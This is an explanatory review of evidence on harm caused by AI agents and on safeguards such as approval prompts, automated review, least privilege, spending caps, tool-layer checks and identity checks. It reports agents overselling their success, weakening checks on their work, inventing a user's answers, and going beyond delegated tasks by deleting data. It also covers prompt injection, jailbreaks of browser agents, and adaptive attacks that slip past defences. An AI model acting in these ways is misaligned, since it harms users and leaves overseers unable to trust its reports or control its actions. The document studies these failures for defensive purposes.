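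Surveys by security vendors need particular care, because vendors have a reason to make the danger look large and surveys usually count organisations that had an incident instead of tasks that ended in harm. If one task in 10,000 ends in harm, about 10 per cent of organisations that run 1,000 tasks a year would have at least one harmful incident, compared with 63 per cent of those that run 10,000 (1 − 0.9999^10,000), even though the agents are equally reliable in both groups. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it.

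### What people let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, is among the few sources on ordinary use. It combines the sample of nearly a million tool calls by outside customers' agents with data from Claude Code. Anthropic could examine the customers' tool calls only one at a time, because it could not tell which ones belonged to the same session. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but these were mostly programming.

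People rarely left Claude Code alone for long. The longest unattended stretches grew in late 2025. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so greater trust or more ambitious users probably explain part of it. These stretches became somewhat shorter from mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and the new users may have given the agent smaller jobs.

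Duration is a poor measure of risk, however. A faster model completes the same work in less time, and deleting the PocketOS database took nine seconds.

Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more, though not every interruption is a near miss. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or a correction (32 per cent). Other reasons included that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent) and that the user already had enough help to continue alone (7 per cent).

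People supervised difficult work less closely than easy work. Among the outside customers' agents, a human appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent for complex ones. Claude Code made up for some of this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. On the hardest tasks, it also stopped more often than its users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

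Results did not necessarily get worse when people supervised agents less. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Claude rated the risk of each tool call from 1, for an action with no consequences if it went wrong, to 10, for one that could cause substantial harm. It rated most calls as low-risk. Calls to retrieve patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while calls to trade cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk but 7.7 for autonomy. The riskiest group Anthropic lists, which involved hidden code for stealing access keys, averaged 6.0. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest calls came from tests. Eighty per cent of all calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

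The 0.8 per cent of calls that appeared irreversible amount to about 8,000 in the sample. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher than the share of calls. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 50 calls would have a 33 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992^50), but they probably cluster in particular jobs, such as writing to customers. Most irreversible actions are harmless. For example, an email cannot be unsent, but it is usually the message the sender wanted to send.

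Anthropic produced these figures about its own products, and outsiders cannot check them. To protect customers' privacy, its researchers did not read the underlying data. Most importantly for this question, the study did not record whether any of these actions did harm.

### Measured rates of misbehaviour

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to giving a rate. The researchers examined 8,600 real sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from their own coding agents. They looked for overselling, where the agent gives a false or misleading picture of its success, and monitor evasion, where it weakens checks on its work without permission. In SWE-chat, 1.8 per cent of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9 per cent severe monitor evasion.

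At that rate, a programmer who runs 100 sessions would have about an 85 per cent chance of at least one severe case of monitor evasion, if sessions are independent. A problem with a small rate per session can therefore affect most heavy users eventually.

The researchers could class a case as "severe" for flagrant misconduct alone, even if no one was harmed. In one example, a software fault returned blank answers to 16 questions an agent had asked its user. The agent invented an answer to each and saved them as the user's decisions. The researchers classed this as severe because the agent had invented so much, although the user noticed and the record was easy to undo. An agent that deleted files through an honest mistake would count under neither heading.

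The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to judge the sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol to challenge every verdict of severe misconduct. This second check should have removed some false alarms, but it could not recover cases the first judge had missed. Each AI model in the study worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so the results do not show which models behave best.

A similar audit could estimate harm. A developer would draw sessions at random, ask users some weeks later whether anything had been lost, and publish the number of sessions and losses. Repeating the audit each year would show whether harm per session was rising.

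The growth in agent use is only roughly known so far. In research on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, had more than doubled since late 2025. This is a much smaller increase than the sevenfold rise in monthly incidents that involved no attacker. But a project counts as active however many tasks its agent does, so the number of tasks may have grown much faster than the number of active projects. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison whether agents have become more or less likely to do harm.

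### The largest losses

The largest sum Wang and colleagues mention is the cryptocurrency payment by an agent that had confused its units. The amount is uncertain because, in headlines, CoinDesk valued the payment at $250,000 and Cointelegraph at $442,000.

Some losses also turned out smaller than they first appeared. PocketOS, the subject of Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), got its data back, and so did SaaStr.

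Misuse has affected more victims at once. In one case, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took data from roughly 200 organisations. ROGUE-AI's catalogue excludes such cases because the agents did what their malicious owners wanted.

Nobody can add these losses up. Kumar and colleagues tried to record each incident's financial loss and whether the damage was reversible, but too few sources included this information for them to analyse it. Their registry also has only one record per event, regardless of how many people were hurt.

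None of the cases Wang and colleagues or METR describe involves a death, a lasting failure of a hospital or power grid, or a loss large enough to threaten a bank. The attacks Switzerland confirmed on two critical infrastructure operators come closest, though the agents in those attacks worked for malicious users. Reporting bias probably matters less for disasters of this size, since they would be hard to conceal.

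The more serious difficulty is that the record is short. Suppose one in 200 harmful incidents were a catastrophe. A record of 72 incidents would contain no catastrophes about 70 per cent of the time (0.995^72). If the catastrophe cost $100 million and the other 199 incidents cost $10,000 each, the average would be about $510,000 per incident. Nearly all of that would come from the catastrophe, which the record would probably not include.

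## Do human approval and limited permissions prevent the harm?

Approving an agent's actions one by one prevents little harm the way most people do it. Limits enforced by software work better, but each stops only certain failures, and attackers can get around some of these limits. All these measures also take time or reduce how much work gets finished, so their value depends on how much damage the agent could do.

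### The approval trial

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the user reads it, understands what the action will do and refuses. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how often users do this.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a prepared test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did not run it. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). Auto mode, an automated check that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

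The announcement also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in ordinary use, outside the trial. That figure alone proves little about how carefully they review the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans, a change in which it has a commercial interest. In *Running auto mode in production*, it advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the trial, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The testers also had none of their own data at risk, so they may have been less careful than a programmer who could lose a database. Even with these doubts, the gap between 13.6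 and 89 per cent is too large for the testers to look like good reviewers.

The catch rates can go into the earlier delegation calculation, in which a task saves $50, mistakes cost $100 per task on average and a review costs $5:

| Reviewer | Share of mistakes caught | Average result per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | −$50.00 |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | −$50.00 |
| Testers, whole trial | 13.6% | −$41.40 |
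| Break-even point | 55% | $0 |
| Automated check | 89% | +$34.00 |

In this case, a tired reviewer's check costs as much as it saves. Adding a tester's approval to the automated check would have caught 6 more commands in 1,053, a benefit of about 57 cents per task for a $5 review. These results assume that reviewers catch real mistakes as often as they caught the planted commands, but real mistakes are often harder to recognise.

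People did much better in an independent experiment with easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. The participants who decided on every action, each described in plain language, blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach. At that rate, the business in the calculation would gain about $4.60 per task by delegating with a $5 review.

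Several differences could explain the better result. The day was short, the descriptions were plain, and more than a third of the actions overreached, so participants had reason to stay alert. Some approvals were also reasonable. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might well want. Yan worked alone and without outside funding, and nobody has repeated the study.

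### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. In Anthropic's trial, testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's refusal rate did not change with session length.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so a system that requests approval for 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that requests it for five. Suppose a session of 100 commands contains one dangerous command near the end. If the agent asks about all 100, the user has roughly a 5 per cent chance of refusing the dangerous one. If a filter instead selects only five commands for approval, it includes the dangerous one 90 per cent of the time. The user, who is not yet tired, refuses it in 17 per cent of those cases. The overall chance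 of refusal is then about 15 per cent (0.9 × 0.17), which is three times higher but still low.

Some users admit that they do not read permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

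Many people eventually turn approval prompts off. According to Anthropic's announcement, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval.

In 31 of the 105 reports, including some with automatic approval, the approval prompts gave the user too little information. A prompt usually shows a command but not its effect, so even an attentive user can approve the wrong thing. In the rebuilt Replit case, the agent erased live records by running the project's tests. If the agent had asked for approval to run the tests, most programmers would have agreed.

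In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. The rule-setting group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and when asked, they approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions, against 40 per cent in the other group. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, although the experiment cannot confirm this. Some of them joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

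### What a person can usefully decide

People pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that people read plans before they answer, though a rejected plan was not necessarily dangerous.

A person knows things the agent may have no way to find out, such as what the request meant, which data is irreplaceable and whether a purchase is worth the price. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, therefore suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. It also recommends letting low-risk actions run automatically, requiring approval for risky ones and never allowing some actions. Under this scheme, Cursor might have asked PocketOS's founder whether it could look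 for other login details. He could have answered sensibly without knowing what the token in the file could do.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should make clear whether the user can reverse the action. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach. If a user refuses only one command, the agent may try to get the same result with another.

People can also supervise an agent by watching its output and interrupting it, as experienced Claude Code users tend to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who do this review approval requests less closely. Watching fails when the damage takes only seconds, as it did at PocketOS. Records of what the agent did would at least help afterwards, but only 20 per cent of the developers kept or audited them.

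### Automated review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how an automated check can replace most approval prompts. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review, since a programmer can inspect and undo such edits. A separate model checks all other actions in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again with more careful reasoning.

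The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the tool outputs, which might contain an attacker's text. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

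In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic wrote that the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

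The check is meant to block actions such as searching for unassigned credentials, as Cursor did. The Replit mistake would be harder to catch because the reviewing model would receive only the command to run the tests, not the files showing that the tests use the live database. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar check at Cursor whose model can open the project's files before it decides, so it could in principle discover that the tests use the live database. Cursor reports that its check blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 per cent of chats lead to an interruption, but it does not report what share of harmful actions the check misses.

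Evidence from ordinary use is weaker than evidence from the trial. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Least privilege and separate credentials

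Least privilege prevents harm by removing the means to do it. An agent without the password to the live database cannot delete that database, whether it misreads its task, decides to ignore a limit or obeys an attacker. The developer can give the agent an account that opens only a test copy and keep the live password in an account the agent cannot use. PocketOS would have kept its data if the token in the file had only allowed managing web domains.

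The principal has to know which credentials the agent can reach, and PocketOS's founder did not. Kodathala's authorisation system addresses this by keeping credentials off the agent's computer, so the agent can't find usable ones by searching its files. The agent refers to a password by name, and a separate server inserts it only after approving the request.

Least privilege cannot prevent mistakes within the permissions that a task requires. An agent that tidies a mailbox needs permission to delete emails, and it can use that permission to delete the wrong ones. Several permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. Maintaining narrow permissions takes work, because someone must adjust them whenever the agent needs a new tool.

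### Spending caps

A spending cap puts the limit in the payment system instead of the prompt. If the bank limits the agent's card to £60, it will decline payment for the traveller's £85 ticket even if the agent has forgotten the limit or decided to exceed it. A similar cap in a cryptocurrency wallet would have stopped the agent that confused its units.

A spending cap has to limit the total as well as each payment. If the only limit is $100 per purchase, an agent stuck in a loop could still spend $5,000 in 50 purchases. A cap also doesn't prevent bad purchases below the limit, and it may block an unusual payment that the user wants.

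### Undo periods

An undo period delays the permanent effect of an action. For example, when someone deletes a storage volume on Railway, the company hides it and keeps the data for 48 hours so that the owner can restore it. This safeguard doesn't require anyone to recognise the danger in advance, which agents and users often fail to do.

An undo period only helps if somebody notices the loss before it ends. This is likely with a missing database, but less likely with a few altered records. The undo period must also cover every route an agent can use to delete data. Railway already had an undo period for deletions on its website, but the agent used a different route.

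Disclosure is much harder to reverse. A company can delete screenshots that an agent published, but not the copies that strangers have made. For emails and payments, the nearest equivalent to reversal is a delay before sending, during which the user can cancel. The delay makes the agent less useful for urgent tasks.

### Tool-layer checks

A tool-layer check is ordinary code that inspects a tool call and allows or blocks it according to fixed rules. It might allow email only to addresses on a list, or block access to certain files. The code makes the decision, so manipulating the model does not change the rules.

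A check by the harness can stop harm that the model cannot detect. In one replication by Wang and colleagues, a tool's description changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to any tool with that name, but in none of 16 when the harness compared a fingerprint of the description with the approved version before each use.

Rules about the form of an action are easier to evade. In one replication, a check blocked the web addresses that a site listed as off-limits to automated visitors. The researchers moved the same data to an unlisted address, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. In another, a check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, so the attacker asked for the balances in an attached spreadsheet, which the check did not read.

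Broad rules pose a different problem because software must first determine which tools they cover. Yan built a system in which a language model sorted 120 tools into categories. In a simulation, a rule of "never" failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have covered and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous, so the error rates would probably be lower for a typical set.

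### Data-flow tracking

Data-flow tracking labels data by where it came from and applies rules based on the labels. In the earlier guesthouse example, a planted sentence made the agent copy private travel notes into an enquiry form. With tracking, the harness would have labelled the notes as private and the website as untrusted. A rule against sending private data to an untrusted site would have stopped the agent from submitting the form, however convincing the planted sentence was.

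The labels are hard to keep accurate once a model has read the text, because it can reword or summarise anything. One cautious solution is to treat everything the model writes after reading the notes as private. Another is to keep untrusted text away from the main agent. Salerno and colleagues describe a design in which a temporary branch of the agent reads the web page and returns only an answer in a fixed format, such as a room price. The harness checks the answer and discards the rest, so the planted sentence never reaches the agent that holds the notes. An attacker could still supply a false price.

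Tracking does little about most accidents. When a coding agent deletes the wrong folder, no data has moved anywhere that a rule forbids.

### Identity checks

An identity check confirms who sent an instruction before the agent acts on it. In Kodathala's system, the user's software signs every message with a secret key and adds the time and a random number that works only once. A separate server verifies the signature and checks whether that person may request that action. An impostor who copies the owner's display name, as happened in the case of the agent Ash, can't sign messages without the key. Resending an old message also fails because its number has already been used.

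Kodathala, who invented the design, tested it on nine relevant failures from the study of live OpenClaw agents and reports that it blocked all nine. A comparable set of rules without identity checks blocked four. In Kodathala's tests on a set of banking tasks, the design stopped all seven harmful actions that attackers induced, but also refused one legitimate first-time payment.

The check cannot screen out unwise requests from the owner, and it does not fully stop prompt injection. If an agent reads planted text while working for its real owner, the resulting action carries the owner's authority, so only the other rules can block it. The check also works only if every action passes through the server. In tests with two agent products, Kodathala found that models used the products' built-in tools instead, bypassing the server.

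### ROGUE-AI's trials of defences

Wang and colleagues tested defences in about half of their replications. They took these defences from the incident reports or from the fixes companies later made. In 25 of the replications, they also tried an adaptive variant, in which they attempted the same harm in a form designed to get past the defence.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm, adaptive variant |
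|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Tool-layer checks, including narrow credentials and caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking, alone or combined with other defences | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

*Totals for the five models, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results.*

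The defences faced different incidents, so comparing the rows gives only a rough ranking. The fall in protection within each row is more informative. Tool-layer checks let through nearly eight times as much harm once the researchers changed the form of the action. Data-flow tracking failed only with Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, probably because rewording a request does not change where the data came from.

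The perfect score for confirmation is weak evidence of how well it would work with real users. The simulated user was a program that approved only actions the task had asked for. It did not get tired, skim or get impatient, and it never faced an adaptive attack. The trial measured how well confirmation works when the answers are almost always right. Suppose an agent would cause harm in 25 of 100 sessions. If its user refused dangerous actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, harm would still occur in about 22.

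### The cost in usefulness

Giving an agent no permissions would give the strongest protection, but the agent would be useless. Wang and colleagues measured part of this trade-off by counting finished tasks. GPT-5.6-luna finished 26 per cent of its tasks when the simulated user had to confirm actions, compared with 40 per cent without a defence. The agent may have stopped to wait for confirmation, or the simulated user may have declined a step that the task needed.

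The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, finished 57 per cent without it and 81 per cent with it. Confirmation is unlikely to have made the models more capable. The sessions with and without it came from different replications, and those with confirmation may have contained easier tasks. The results therefore do not establish that confirmation generally makes agents much less useful. GPT-5.6-luna finished 18 of 27 tasks with data-flow tracking, so an agent can remain useful under that defence.

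The value of a limit depends on how much damage the agent could do. If an automated check wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of actions, a task of 50 actions has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996^50). If every false alarm ended the task and lost the $50 saving, false alarms would cost about $9 per task on average. When mistakes cost an average of $100 per task, a check that catches 83 per cent of them saves $83, so it is clearly worth having. If the worst mistake costs $1,000 instead of $100,000, the average falls to $1 and the same check saves only 83 cents, which is less than the $9 lost to false alarms. In practice, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, so the check is worthwhile at lower stakes too.

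Restrictions can also make people less safe if they are so annoying that people turn them off. Anthropic found that about 48 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules broad enough to let nearly any command run without a prompt. A limit that blocks fewer actions may therefore prevent more harm than a strict one, if people are more likely to leave it on.

### Accidents, attackers and misuse

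The same measure can work well against one source of harm and fail against another. These assessments combine the experiments with how each measure works:

| Measure | Accidents and overreach | Outside attackers | Misuse by the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | Useful for a few clear decisions, poor for constant prompts | Weak when the action looks routine | None |
| Automated check | Catches most obvious dangers, can miss hidden ones | Useful as an extra barrier | Little if the user can switch it off |
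| Least privilege | Strong outside the task's permissions | Strong outside the task's permissions | None if the principal sets the permissions |
| Spending cap | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Little, unless someone else sets it |
| Undo period | Strong for deletion if somebody notices in time | Helps with deletion, not theft | Can help the victim recover deleted data |
| Tool-layer check | Strong for foreseeable mistakes | Weaker once attackers adapt | None if the principal writes the rules |
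| Data-flow tracking | Helps with accidental leaks only | Strong against leaks through planted text | None |
| Identity check | Little | Strong against impostors | Little, since the principal's identity is genuine |

Combining measures makes sense when they fail for different reasons. Least privilege limits the damage from a planted instruction that the model did not recognise, and an undo period lets people reverse deletions that the agent had permission to make. An automated check can also add protection against attackers. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and in 6 per cent with Codex's automated review. Newer Claude models almost never followed the instructions even without a check, but the attacks were not developed against those models.

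When the person directing an agent is malicious, the only remaining limits are those set by potential victims and service providers. For example, in one intrusion, a single stolen token led to full control of the victim's cloud systems within about three hours. A token with narrower permissions would have given the attacker much less access.

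## Are agents riskier than other uses of general-purpose AI?

A model can generally do more damage as an agent than as a chat assistant, because nobody has to act on its output before the harm occurs. Many models also refuse fewer harmful requests when they have tools. But some of the most serious reported harms involve conversation alone, and in 2012 a trading program without a language model lost far more money than was lost in any AI agent accident whose cost is known. Today's agents also lack abilities that the most extreme scenarios require.

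### The same failures at two levels of autonomy

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared failures in which a person took part in every step with failures in which the system led the work. They started from 3,754 records in two public repositories, checked 950 candidates against their sources and kept 695 incidents in which a deployed system failed in its dealings with people. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include many chatbots, so the study comes close to comparing chat assistants with agents.

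Two of the researchers described what had failed in 200 randomly chosen incidents. Over more than 16 rounds of revision, they grouped the descriptions into 12 kinds of failure, several of which can occur in a single incident. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning the user was involved in each of the system's contributions. In the other 242, the agent made and carried out decisions while the user delegated, approved or watched.

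| Failure | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|
| Users don't know they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| Users can't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Users can't see what the system is doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| It goes beyond what users thought they had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
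| Nobody notices an error before it spreads | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Users see the failure but have no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody can repair the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Its behaviour drifts over repeated use | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
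| Users come to depend on it unhealthily | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

*Incidents at each level, with percentages calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts.*

All 12 types of failure occur at both levels of autonomy, and going beyond the task is equally common at each. The clearest difference is that users saw the failure too late to stop it in 22 per cent of the high-autonomy incidents, compared with 1 per cent of the others.

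These counts describe what people reported, so they cannot show that agents fail more often than chatbots. The researchers also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total. None of the 23 needed a new category. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most high-autonomy cases come from the later years, so part of the contrast is between older and newer products. The same 12 categories cover both levels, which is unsurprising because most cases were low-autonomy when the researchers drew up the categories.

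Individual cases are more informative about what autonomy changes. The consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report with references invented by an AI model. An academic noticed them after publication. In a high-autonomy case, the coding agent Lovable wrote a login check backwards, so it admitted people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Nobody caught either error in time, but readers could inspect the false references, while the faulty check was already controlling access to people's data.

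Agents can also harm people who never used them. One agent was exploring a gym's booking system for its user when it removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place.

Actions tend to be harder to reverse than statements. Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted a user's entire drive partition. The command it used bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. But statements can also be hard to correct. Microsoft's Copilot wrongly accused a German journalist of crimes he had reported on, and the accusation disappeared for only three days before returning.

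Wang and colleagues conclude that much depends on how the deployer sets up the system, not only on the model. If the shopping agent that bought the expensive eggs had been able to report prices but not to pay, it would have given its user a list of prices instead of buying the eggs.

### Do models refuse less when they act?

An agent helps a malicious user if it carries out requests that the same model would refuse in conversation. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100 harmful browser tasks and a matching chat request for each. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12 per cent of the chat requests and 74 per cent of the browser tasks. The gap was smaller for some other models, such as Claude 3 Opus (2 and 11 per cent). *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a second study in which a web agent did not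 refuse 46.6 per cent of malicious tasks, although its model refused all of them in conversation.

The browser experiment changed the requests as well as the tools. The researchers added details to the browser tasks, such as a recipient's email address, which may make a refusal more or less likely. Experiments in 2026 kept the requests the same.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that combined text with an image. Each model answered once without tools and once with tools for zooming, labelling objects, reading text and running code. With tools, every model failed to refuse more often, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The increase was 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

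The researchers suspected that tool outputs bury the original request, and repeating the request and image just before the final answer did reduce failures. Failures also became more common as models made more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence because a model that is going to comply may use more tools. The content of the tool outputs seemed not to matter. The failure rate was almost the same with a fake zoom tool that returned the original image (34.2 per cent) as with a real one (34.0 per cent).

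Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found a much larger effect in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It refused 58 per cent of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3 per cent as an agent. The researchers then examined the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, h, once the model has read a request. By comparing the average activity for harmful and harmless requests, they found a direction, r, that is linked to refusal. The score for a new request is:

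s = h·r / ‖r‖

A higher score means that the activity looks more like the activity for a request the model would refuse. In the chat format, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 93 per cent of the time. In the agent format, this fell to 74 per cent; chance would give 50 per cent.

Most of the drop came from the tool descriptions, which developers usually write in a structured computer format. When the researchers rewrote them as plain text, the figure recovered to 89 per cent. When they kept the format but replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, it reached only 78 per cent. Training on tool use may have taught the model to associate this format with taking action. The researchers built a safeguard that first judges each request using the plain-text descriptions, and it raised the average refusal rate of four models from 23.8 to 70.6 per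 cent.

Calling a tool may in itself make a model's answers slightly more harmful. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), nine small models received the same web text either through a tool call or pasted into the user's message with labels imitating a tool's output. Eight of the nine gave more harmful answers with the real call, but the difference was at most a third of a point on a five-point scale, and for one of the eight it could easily be chance.

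Products built on the same model can differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, running each model alone and inside five harnesses for scientific research. With direct requests, compliance was higher inside the harness than for the model alone in 10 of the 20 pairings of model and harness, the same in six and lower in four. The largest increase was for GPT-5.2, which complied with 2 per cent of requests alone and 72 per cent inside a harness called DrugAgent. None of the harnesses increased compliance by the newest model, GPT-6-Luna.

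Lee and colleagues then used an automated attack that rewords a request after each refusal. Compliance rose in 19 of the 20 combinations. GPT-6-Luna complied with 2 per cent of the requests on its own but with 8 to 30 per cent inside the harnesses. The researchers ran this attack only once. An AI model judged the answers, so some of the chemistry in them may have been wrong.

| Experiment | Model | Not refused, or complied with, in chat | With tools or a harness |
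|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 12% | 74% |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 97% |
| Takehi and colleagues | Average of 11 models | 32% | 38% |
| Lee and colleagues, DrugAgent | GPT-5.2 | 2% | 72% |

*Results for direct requests. The experiments used different requests and measures, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.*

An agent can refuse a request in its final message after already acting on it. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools for jobs in fields such as medicine and finance, and asked for data the models were not supposed to access. All six sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused in their final message. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised. In these cases, the final message did not reveal the planted personal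 data, so the refusal still offered some protection. But if the forbidden call had deleted the data or sent it elsewhere, the refusal would have come too late to prevent that.

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents were least safe at the start of a conversation and became safer after a few routine tasks, which does not fit the idea that long agent sessions erode refusals. It attributes this to routine requests gradually activating the model's role as a careful agent. Takehi and colleagues measured tool calls within a single request, so both findings may be correct.

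It also seems possible to narrow the gap. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks in a basic harness. When the harness included a separate safety check and made refusal an available action, the agents refused over 90 per cent of harmful tasks and still completed most harmless ones.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is the wrong measure of safety for agents, because the harm comes from an agent exceeding the authority its user granted, and the text of a request may not show how much authority that was. This is convincing for accidents such as the loss of PocketOS's database, since nobody would have wanted the agent to refuse the routine job that led to it. The argument is less convincing for misuse, where the user grants the authority and a refusal may be the only thing that prevents the harm.

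### Where chat is the larger concern

Emotional dependence can develop through conversation alone. It makes up much of the taxonomy's dependence category, in which 49 of the 54 incidents involved low autonomy. Wang and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who formed an intense attachment to a companion chatbot over ten months and died by suicide. A lawsuit alleges that the chatbot fuelled the attachment. A Belgian man also died by suicide after a chatbot reinforced his anxiety about the climate. These deaths are more serious than the deletion of any database, though it is hard to establish how much the conversations contributed to them.

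Developers test for such harms separately, and a model can get worse at handling them without becoming much less safe when it acts as an agent. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 resisted attacks on agents about as well as earlier models but gave some worse answers to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the system prompt of its chat product.

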